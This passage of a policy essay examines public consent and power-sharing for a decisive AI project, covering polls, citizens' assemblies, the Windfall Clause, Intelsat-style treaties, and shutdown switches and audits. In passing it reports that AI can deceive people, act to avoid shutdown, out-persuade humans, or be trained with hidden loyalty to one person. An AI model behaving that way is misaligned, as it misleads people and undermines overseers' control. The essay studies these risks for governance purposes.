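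Consent under this kind of pressure can be genuine. A patient who agrees to an operation because her disease will otherwise kill her has consented, even though she has no good alternative. But a surgeon who had deliberately infected her could not claim that she consented. Drexler's warnings are legitimate to the extent that the danger does not depend on the country giving them. But a country that warns its rival about the race is also in it, and can make the warning more frightening by going faster. It would have a much better case if it offered to slow down on the same terms as its rival.

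Drexler also suggests that if a country rejects mutual security while understanding that it is feasible, it signals possible hostile intent, and that further military preparations against it would be a natural response. This inference is too hasty, because the country might doubt that the verification works or suspect that its rival designed the defences to favour itself. Asking for agreement also has little point if every refusal counts as hostility.

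The payoff table has only two players, while some 190 other countries share the danger. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a later forum proposal, would use coercive cooperation to bring many states into a common system, and predicts that this will become politically possible as the risks of having no such system become apparent. Pressuring a state is easier to justify if it could build a catastrophic AI than if it could not. A small country with no advanced data centres endangers nobody by refusing to sign, so the states that want its approval should have to persuade it.

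## Ways of obtaining public consent

A government may agree to a plan that its people have never heard of and would reject if they had. In a television interview in November 2026, Dario Amodei said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few companies were making decisions about AI. Anderson Cooper then asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Amodei answered, "No one." Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, defends this arrangement. It argues that fearful voters would block most inventions, and that customers already influence companies through what they buy.

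*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for handing a decision to the public is stronger when the decision burdens outsiders, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting the public. A pivotal project meets all three conditions, since people cannot opt out of a risk of extinction the way they can decline to buy a phone.

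### What makes consent valid

Medical consent is a familiar model for public consent. A patient who joins a drug trial must know the main risks and be able to refuse without losing her ordinary treatment. Nobody may deceive or pressure her, and she must be able to leave the trial later. If one of these conditions is missing, her signature does much less to justify including her in the trial.

The same conditions apply when a public approves a pivotal project, but they are harder to meet. A group decides by some voting rule, and people who lose the vote have at most accepted that rule. Unlike the patient, they have not consented to the result. The public must also be able to withdraw before the irreversible step.

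| Method | Information | Real option to refuse | Freedom from manipulation | Chance to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A few sentences in the question | No, the result binds nobody | Wording can steer answers | None |
| Referendum | Whatever the campaigns supply | Yes, for a majority | Open to mass persuasion | Only through another vote |
| Elected legislature | Hearings, and secret evidence if the law allows | Yes, for one country | Open to lobbying | Repeal |
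| Citizens' assembly | Days or weeks of briefings | Only if someone has promised to obey | Easier to protect, but organisers pick the experts | Only if it can meet again |
| AI representatives | Potentially excellent | Depends on who holds the rights at the start | Depends on who built the AI | Fast, until the act is irreversible |

### How large a majority

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed the choice of a voting rule. They weighed the harm that a decision imposes on people who opposed it against the burden of reaching a decision, including the time spent bargaining. The harm falls as the required majority rises, and it disappears under unanimity because anyone who expects to be harmed can refuse until someone compensates them. The burden of deciding rises with the required majority and becomes very high near unanimity, when each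 remaining hold-out can demand a lot in return for agreeing. The best threshold minimises the sum of the harm and the burden, and there is no special reason why it should be just over half.

Suppose k is the share of voters who must agree, the harm to dissenters is 100(1 − k)², and the effort of reaching a decision is 50k². The sum of the two is lowest when k is two thirds. If the decision is irreversible and the harm to dissenters is ten times as great, the best threshold rises to about 95 per cent.

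| Share that must agree | Total cost, ordinary decision | Irreversible, and waiting is cheap | Irreversible, and waiting is ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 37.5 | 262.5 | 375 |
| Two thirds | 33.3 | 133.3 | 333 |
| 95% | 45.4 | 47.6 | 454 |
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 500 |

The last column assumes that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger of delay. The cost of deciding is then also ten times as great, and the best threshold falls back to two thirds. Irreversibility therefore supports a very high threshold only if waiting is fairly safe. People who disagree about how soon a rival will build something lethal will also disagree about how large a majority to require, even if they care equally about dissenters.

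As long as waiting is fairly safe, it makes sense to set a high threshold of public support for launching a project and a low one for pausing it, because people can end a pause later. Buchanan and Tullock hoped everyone could agree on such rules in advance, since nobody knows which side of future votes they will be on. But a leading AI developer does know which side it will be on, so other people should set the thresholds before it has a project to propose.

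### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks, organised their Statement on Superintelligence, which appears in full in FLI's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Five Nobel laureates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

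Requiring both conditions is sensible, because scientists can judge whether a system is safe but have no special right to decide whether people should have to live with it. But the Statement does not define "strong" or "public", so support from 60 per cent of Americans might be enough, or it might take a majority in every large country. It also requires public buy-in only to lift the ban, not to impose it.

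FLI released a poll with the Statement. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 American adults and published the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all intellectual tasks, that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. A year later, the firm asked registered voters a simpler question, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). Two broader polls date from autumn 2026. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports one by AP-NORC, a research centre, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

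| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once people have confirmed it is safe and controllable, 5% as quickly as possible |
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |
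| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September 2026, in Labow | 2,140 US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, about a quarter about right |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH | US adults from an Ipsos panel | AI's effect on society | 57% bad, 42% good |

AP-NORC used the strongest method of these polls, because it drew its sample at random from a panel built to represent the whole country. But its question was about the speed of AI in general, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may not oppose superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in its September poll wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

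FLI's poll comes closest to the question that matters for a pivotal project, but FLI was campaigning for a ban when it published the results. The 5 per cent figure does not show that everyone else wants to stop. Bryson Gillette classed 16 per cent of adults as "bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions, and another 16 per cent as ambiguous. Some answers were also hard to reconcile. Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

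No poll can authorise a project, because the respondents don't know the terms of any actual plan and have no power to refuse it. If 70 per cent of Americans came to favour superintelligence, politicians would have a good reason to propose a law permitting it, but the developer would still have no permission. Polls are more useful for showing that a claim of consent is false. A company that claimed public support for building superintelligence would have to explain why 58 per cent of voters opposed it. It couldn't cite its sales as evidence of support either, because half of the respondents in the ABC poll said AI was good for them personally, although most thought it was bad for society.

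### Referendums and legislatures

A referendum gives the public a real power to refuse. It also gives people who lose a reason to accept the result, since each had the same vote as everyone else. But most voters will spend little time on the question, which has to be short. A ballot drafted in March might describe a system that is out of date by the vote in September. Nobody could hold a world referendum soon, because many countries have no reliable electoral roll and some governments would never allow a free vote. Several countries could vote on the same question on the same day, which would be a large improvement on a vote in the host country alone.

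Another difficulty, which Altman (2026) describes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, is that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. A referendum on a pivotal project could therefore involve AI at every stage, including the choice of the question.

Legislatures can get better information, because their members can question a developer's staff for days and compel evidence that the developer would prefer to keep private. They can also refuse consent, or change their minds later. In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence at home and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti calls the bill the first of its kind. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws. If Parliament passed the bill, a later Parliament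 could repeal it.

Legislators' approval counts as public consent only if voters chose them with some idea of what they would do. For AI, the connection between votes and policy is weak. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 per cent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. Another objection is that legislatures act too slowly. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei as saying that representative governments might one day contribute to the written principles for Anthropic's models, but that he would not involve them today "because the legislative process is so slow". That objection is reasonable for the details of a chatbot's behaviour, which change every few months, but decisions to build superintelligence are much rarer, and lawmakers who began in time could set the conditions years ahead.

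### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Its members have time to study the question, which voters lack, and they don't have to worry about donors or re-election. But the rest of the public has to trust members it did not choose.

AI companies have already tried smaller exercises of this kind. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 Americans, who proposed principles for an AI model online and voted on one another's suggestions. Anthropic was not obliged to use any of the principles, but it removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. According to Ovadya and colleagues, it later used one of the principles in training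 a model that it released.

Meta held a larger exercise with Stanford University in the same year. Around 1,500 people, selected to represent Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, discussed chatbots in small online groups. Most thought it acceptable for a chatbot to draw on a user's past conversations as long as the user knew. Their conclusions informed Meta's policies but did not bind the company.

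Obsolete dismisses Anthropic's exercise as dressed-up "market research", because participants could say how they would change the technology but not whether it should exist. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents the exercise as public consent to the technology, but not of the participants, who took a real question seriously.

A citizens' assembly can write legislation when a government has agreed to take it seriously. In an essay in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues), Claudia Chwalisz describes how Paris's permanent Citizens' Assembly wrote a bill on homelessness. Its members met three times with politicians and officials to turn 43 ideas into 20 measures. They approved the text unanimously, and the city council adopted it in July 2024. Chwalisz calls this the first time a major political body had directly passed legislation written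 by a citizens' assembly. The council had written the assembly into its rules in 2021, invited opposition parties throughout, and promised to review progress after a year. The assembly could not have passed the bill without the councillors, who still had the final vote.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both governments and AI companies. If it had 1,000 members, allocated by population, India and China would have about 175 each and the United States about 42. The assembly would be a far better sample of the people at risk than any existing body, but an American president would be asked to obey a group in which Americans held 4 per cent of the seats. It could start with an advisory role, and its advice would be most useful if the leading countries had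 promised beforehand to respond publicly.

### The Democracy Levels

These exercises differ most in how much power the organisers gave up. Ovadya and colleagues measure this with a scale from L0 to L5, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The table applies the scale to Anthropic's delay in training its next model. The L0 row describes what happened, and the other rows are hypothetical.

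| Level | Who holds the power | The delay at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0, unilateral | The company alone | Anthropic decides whether to delay and when to resume |
| L1, informing | The company, after hearing the public | A citizens' panel recommends eight weeks, and Anthropic does as it thinks best |
| L2, specifying | The public process, unless the company uses a veto procedure it fixed in advance | The panel's eight weeks apply unless Anthropic can overrule them on grounds it published earlier |
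| L3, binding | The public process, on questions the company chooses to put to it | Anthropic asks the panel and must wait the eight weeks |
| L4, initiating | The public process, which starts automatically | Every training run above a certain size triggers a binding panel |
| L5, metagovernance | A system of public bodies with checks on one another | These bodies also decide what triggers a panel and how it works |

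Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise at about L1. It could have reached L2 if the company had set criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt those principles. Meta's forum is also at L1. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings regularly bind the company, but only at L1 when it advises on general policy.

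A process can reach a high level without being democratic, as with the Oversight Board, which was never meant to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess a process's quality, including whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the authority can legally and technically bind itself to the result. They warn that moving up the levels with a poor process can commit everyone to a bad decision. For a pivotal project, a badly informed L3 panel could be worse than a well-informed L1 panel that the developer takes seriously.

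The level also depends on the decision. A company could reach L5 on its chatbot's tone and remain at L0 on whether to build a superintelligence. A claim that a company has "democratised" its AI is therefore unclear unless it specifies which decision the public now controls.

### Bargaining between AI representatives

Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, hopes that AI will let people negotiate directly with one another. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap. Today, millions of people cannot bargain with one another because finding each other, agreeing terms and enforcing them costs too much. Krier expects personal AI advocates to cut these costs to almost nothing. For example, the AI of a family whose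 child has asthma could set a high price for diesel lorries entering the street, and a lorry's AI could pay or choose another route.

Krier wants to lower what Buchanan and Tullock call decision-making costs. If AI cut these to a tenth in the earlier example of an ordinary decision, the best threshold would rise from two thirds to about 95 per cent. Society could then protect dissenters on matters where it now outvotes them. This may be the best reason to hope that AI will make government by consent easier.

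Even when bargaining is easy, someone can still hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests that neighbours form a club in which each person privately states the least they would accept, and software combines these figures into a single offer to the developer. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price and an inflated figure may prevent the deal. This holds if the developer fixes its price per person before anyone answers. If the highest demand sets the price, whoever makes it still has a reason to exaggerate. Krier would also charge a fee on very high demands and require any group that vetoes a project to compensate the people who lose out as a result.

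These charges are reasonable for a block of flats, but they would undermine the option to refuse a project that might kill everyone. Someone who put a very high price on her own life would owe a fee for doing so, and if her group blocked the launch, the group might have to compensate billions of people for the medicines they did not get.

Before the bargaining starts, somebody must also decide who holds which rights. Suppose a data centre is worth £10 million to its developer and does £8,000 of harm to each of 1,000 residents, a total of £8 million. If the residents have a right to clean air, the developer must pay them at least £8 million. If the developer has a right to pollute, it pays nothing, and the residents cannot afford the £10 million it would want in return for stopping. The data centre goes ahead either way, but the residents are at least £8 million better off if they hold the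 right. Krier accepts that assigning these rights is a collective choice, which he would leave to existing law and democratic politics. For some community decisions, he would also replace prices with equal votes.

Krier concedes that the system cannot deal with catastrophic risks. A terrorist with a pathogen will not bargain, and he thinks the state must forbid actions that threaten civilisation. So his proposal could not be used to authorise a pivotal project, though it could help people negotiate the project's terms, such as how to share the gains or where to build the power stations. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, in the same collection as Chwalisz, criticise AI simulations that replace public participation with a model's picture of what people want. An advocate that asks its owner before agreeing to anything important would largely avoid that objection.

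### Secrecy about capabilities

Even a well-designed process fails if people don't know what they are approving. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey tested what Americans knew about existing AI. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to avoid being shut down. Among high scorers, 79 per cent called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers. Better information might therefore change public opinion, although the groups also differed in age and education.

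That test covered facts anyone could look up, but a developer may also have a system that outsiders have never seen. In the example of the three citizens, B gains from the plan if its risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent but not if the risk is above 9.1 per cent. If C tells B that the risk is 5 per cent when C's own engineers estimate 12 per cent, B's agreement is worthless, because knowing the engineers' estimate would have changed B's decision.

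The developer needs to tell the public honestly what the system can do, what could go wrong, how likely the developer thinks this is, and which experts disagree. It need not disclose the system's design, since people can consent without that knowledge, just as patients can consent to surgery without knowing how to perform it. A citizens' assembly or a legislative committee could examine more sensitive evidence in private, as juries sometimes do, and publish its conclusion. Approval should cover only the capabilities that the developer disclosed. If the system turned out to have much greater capabilities, the developer would have to stop and seek approval again.

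### Persuasion by AI

A developer could disclose everything and still get the answer it wanted if its AI were persuasive enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI's persuasiveness in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the second experiment,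 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The third experiment tested professional canvassers.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
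| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also persuaded 48 per cent of the people who had initially opposed a proposal, while the human groups persuaded between 24 and 34 per cent. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

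The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human writing speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

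Suppose a country of 50 million voters holds a referendum on a project that 45 per cent favour and 55 per cent oppose. Supporters need to convert one opponent in eleven. If an AI converted 48 per cent of the people it talked to, it would have to talk to about 5 million opponents just before the vote. Human persuaders who converted 30 per cent would need over 8 million conversations, or nearly two million hours of work. The example exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the participants in the experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long chat, and most voters would leave such a chat early. The experiments also tested only written conversation between strangers.

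Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This is a strong argument for holding two votes on an irreversible project, at least six months apart, and requiring both to pass. Supporters could campaign again before the second vote, but a single short campaign would no longer be enough to win.

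Changing someone's mind with true and relevant facts is not manipulation, so a successful AI campaign would not by itself invalidate the result. It could do so if the AI relied on false claims or only one side had access to it. Labelling messages as AI-generated is unlikely to be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive. Limiting campaign AIs to human speed and message length looks more promising because doing so removed the AI's advantage in the experiment, but the limit would be hard to enforce against anyone running their own model.

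Equal access to AI would not protect voters from the companies that supply it to both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could decide which positions its models will argue for. The kind of personal advocate Krier describes could have even more influence, because it would talk to its owner every day, and effects that fade after one conversation might not fade after hundreds. A developer seeking public approval for a pivotal project should therefore not supply the AI that advises people on whether to approve it.

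## Ways of spreading power and benefits

Even after the public has studied a pivotal project and approved it on stated terms, people need a way to hold the developer to those terms once the project succeeds. The terms may cover income, such as a yearly payment to everyone, or control, meaning a say in what the AI does and who can change its instructions. Sharing income is easier to arrange, but it does not secure a share of control.

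### Income without control

Imagine an AI company with 100 million shares that all earn the same profit. The public owns 99 million of them, with one vote each. The founders own the other million, with 1,000 votes each. The public receives 99 per cent of the profit, but the founders have 91 per cent of the votes. They can elect the whole board, which can stop paying dividends and spend the money on a larger AI or a private army. Shareholders could sue, but courts usually let directors decide what dividends to pay.

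People who receive most of the profit can buy some influence with it, for example by funding political parties. But the founders can cut off the money as soon as anyone uses it against them. The public would be safer with most of the votes and little of the profit, because it could then elect a board that lowered prices or raised wages.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the best-known plan for sharing income. AI companies would promise now to donate part of any enormous profits they make later. The donation rate would rise with a company's profit, measured as a share of the world's output, much as income tax rates rise with income.

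In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when the world's output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Company's profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |

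The company owes $488.12 billion a year, a little under 10 per cent of its profit. Divided equally among ten billion people, that is about $49 each. The payments become substantial only if the company takes over much of the economy. If its profit were half of the world's output, it would owe about $5,800 per person a year. It would keep $75.6 trillion a year, or 28 per cent of the world's output, which it could spend on political influence.

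The promise is cheap to make early because few companies will ever have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1 per cent chance of such profits and would then owe the same sum every year for ever. They put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (This looks low, because discounting those payments from 2060 at their rate of 10 per cent a year gives about $1 billion.) They argue that the low expected cost also makes the promise lawful for American directors, because courts judge a decision by what the directors could foresee. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005 that later earned him over $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been unreasonable pay for a company that size if anyone had expected it.

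The recipients have no veto. The company chooses whether to sign, and the proposal leaves open who would distribute the money. Once the company has won, only the contract and the courts could make it pay. It would also have lost its reason for signing, because a large debt that was once unlikely would now be certain. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and concede that the clause alone probably cannot stop a company from deliberately breaking its word.

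One loophole is in the schedule itself. If the company split into five, each earning $1 trillion, each would owe only $7.32 billion, for a total of $36.6 billion instead of $488 billion. A contract could treat companies with the same owners as one, but five real competitors with the same earnings would still owe very little.

Many people would object that elected governments should tax these profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may be better overall and would let the clause shrink as taxes rose, but they reply that a clause needs only a company's agreement, whereas a tax needs a political majority, and that donations can cross borders more easily than tax revenue. *Democratising AI* (2023), which treats the clause as a middle way, adds that generative AI draws its value from centuries of human work in its training data, which is a reason to share the money internationally.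 The reply is convincing for people outside the company's host country, whom its tax system mostly leaves out. A tax is better for that country's own citizens because they can vote on how to spend it.

### Open Global Investment

Shares can give people votes as well as income. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, sell shares to investors worldwide, and follow the host government's rules. Bostrom holds this view without great conviction. Part of the proposal's appeal is that today's AI industry already resembles it.

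In his fullest example, a single American company works with the government's support. Foreign governments may buy shares, including those America regards as rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The company may issue several classes of share, including the 1,000-vote shares in the example above. He would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but allows that founders might receive the high-vote shares.

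Most people could not afford a meaningful stake. The richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth, and shares are probably distributed even more unequally. Bostrom estimates that the world's shareholdings have a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale of inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For a project that the US government owned on behalf of all Americans equally, he calculates about 0.96, because 95.8 per cent of humanity would own nothing.

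By that measure, open investment is somewhat more equal. But both figures are close to the maximum, and the average doesn't show who gains from each model. A poor American would have the same stake as any other citizen in a national project, but almost none in a company that sold its shares. A poor Nigerian would have almost no stake in either. If votes were allocated in proportion to wealth, the richest 1 per cent would need very few allies to form a majority.

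Bostrom replies that the fair comparison is with other realistic arrangements, most of which would give poor people even less. Charities, religious organisations and national investment funds could buy shares for them, and governments could tax the profits. The plan would work better if it did not depend on anyone's generosity. A host government could require the company to place, say, a fifth of its shares in a fund for everyone on Earth before receiving any public support.

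The host government has the strongest veto, since it could ban a product or stop development until the company met the government's safety standards. Shareholders could outvote the founders only if they held enough voting shares. Other governments could keep the company's products out of their markets, or sue in American courts if the company neglected a public benefit required by its charter.

After the company succeeds, its host government may be tempted to seize it. To prevent this, Bostrom relies partly on property law, which courts and businesses have tested for far longer than any new AI treaty. He also expects powerful investors, in America and abroad, to defend rules that protect their own money. As a last resort, countries that hosted some of the data centres could seize them, or a set number of keyholders could disable the hardware remotely. These safeguards would work better against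 the government than against the founders. If the two cooperated, foreign investors would mostly have to rely on the data centres abroad.

Foreign governments might also object that shares do not make them safe. The United States could pay Chinese investors their dividends while keeping the best AI for its own armed forces. Bostrom concedes that shareholding is not enough to make rivals give up their own projects today, but argues that it might make them a little less desperate, whereas a purely American project would give them more reason to race. That is plausible, but open investment would then supplement an arms agreement rather than replace it.

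### A multinational project modelled on Intelsat

In a multinational project, governments would share control directly. The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, is one of the more encouraging precedents. The United States could have built a worldwide satellite network alone, but in 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. Five years later the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

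According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat gave each country votes based on its expected use of the network, and America began with 60.1 per cent. (The true figure was probably nearer 61, because new members could take up to 17 per cent of each founder's votes, which would have reduced 60.1 to 49.9, below the guaranteed American minimum of 50.5.) America could therefore block anything. But on fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed the agreement of members with another 12.5 per cent, and so needed some European support. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for certain decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not prevent them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

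The 1964 agreement was provisional and obliged the United States to convene talks on a permanent one. The talks opened in 1969 and led to the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much America used the network. Intelsat took over management from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system, during a transition that lasted until 1979. The new agreement also created an assembly in which every member state had one vote and matters of substance needed a two-thirds majority. The assembly dealt mainly with general policy, while a board whose membership depended on investment handled daily business.

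So a leading power gave up much of its control on terms it had accepted in advance, although it had expected the permanent agreement to be less favourable. It had good reasons to comply, since its satellites were worth little without ground stations that other countries had to build or permit on their territory, and satellites could not help America conquer anyone who complained. A government with superintelligence might need much less from its partners, and might be able to conquer those who complained.

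Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries that matter to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project without its permission, and companies would build the AI under contract.

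| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | Forethought's AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American vote | About 60%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Rule for major decisions | America plus 12.5%, or 8.5% in some cases | Two thirds of states in the assembly | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders |
| Who runs the work | An American company | Intelsat, after a transition | Companies under contract |
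| Plan for replacing the rules | Duty to open new talks | None comparable | New agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner |

America would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that followed the rules without joining would share 10 per cent, half divided equally and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, India would get about 1 per cent of the project, although it has more than a sixth of the world's people. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no votes.

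That last detail could undo part of the protection. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, America would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. The only remaining safeguard would be the rule that two thirds of the founders must also agree. With nine founders, any four could block a major decision, such as when to deploy a model or what goals to give it, and America could block one by itself.

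The project would also give America's partners some physical means of enforcing the rules. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt its model weights, the numbers that store what an AI has learned, and divide them among the founders. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Partners could also threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. These measures are stronger than a promise, but somebody must decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building where that happens may be able to copy it, so the partners would need their own inspectors inside.

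The most serious objection is to the choice of founders. Forethought itself calls the group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It replies that the likely alternative is America deciding alone, and that a UN-led project would be more legitimate but less feasible. Giving eight allies a say is better than giving none, but it does little for Brazil or Indonesia. China, which could join only as an ordinary member, may prefer to race. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead large enough for the project to slow down later. If rivals kept pace, the world would have AI from these larger training runs without the chance to slow down.

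### Deterrence and monitoring by several states

Another proposal would give more states the power to stop a dangerous project. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few remote sites, develop AI there, and monitor how members used it. Its first leaders could act quickly, like the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled heavy industry after the Second World War. The organisation would later return more of the computing power to its members, under quotas based partly on population and need.

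If a large enough minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, considered a project dangerous, they could together turn off its computers, and no single state could block the shutdown. The organisation could also cut a rule-breaking state off from the best models, and later from computing power altogether. In an extreme case, a state could attack a site with missiles, which is why the sites would be far from cities. The threat of attack is also meant to restrain the organisation itself, in case someone takes control of it.

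The low threshold makes it hard for powerful countries to protect a dangerous project, and it need not cause many needless shutdowns. Suppose there are 20 members and any six can order a shutdown. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, a needless shutdown happens about 1 per cent of the time. But if six allies always vote together, the chance rises to just over 10 per cent, and they could also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute.

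A leader would comply for fear of losing its computers, at least while it could not hide others. Better algorithms weaken this protection every year, because a secret project can do more with the same chips. The proposal would therefore lower the limit on private computing as algorithms improve, which would bring more ordinary research under the organisation's control.

The most serious objection is that missiles aimed at data centres could start the war they are meant to prevent. Supporters reply that frightened states would consider such attacks anyway, and that agreed inspections and remote switches would give them safer options first. This is a good argument for the inspections and switches, but missiles add much less, because a state with nuclear weapons might well retaliate if someone bombed even a remote site on its territory. The plan would also require the leading powers to hand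 over the computers their lead depends on, which is far more than the United States and China have been willing to discuss.

### Limits inside the project

None of these arrangements would help much if a few insiders could take over the AI before shareholders or governments noticed. A ruler with obedient AI no longer needs the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. In 2025 Forethought published work on how a small group could use AI to seize power, and on safeguards that would make this harder. The main safeguards are dividing access to the most capable systems, having independent people oversee their use, and training the systems to refuse to help anyone seize power unlawfully.

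Dividing access means no executive or general can use the best AI alone. A company might need approval from two departments before giving the AI a military task. Parliament and the courts could have systems of similar quality, so that the government isn't the only branch with expert help in planning, law and computer security. Wider access also creates more chances for theft and misuse, but the other branches don't need every dangerous ability. A parliamentary committee can look for a hidden plot with an AI that can't design weapons.

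Independent overseers would keep records of important instructions and check that nobody had trained the AI to be secretly loyal to one person. They need access to the training process as well as the finished system, because a well-hidden loyalty might appear only when a particular person gave a particular order. They also need to be employed by someone other than the people they watch, because an auditor's veto is weak if the chief executive can dismiss the auditor.

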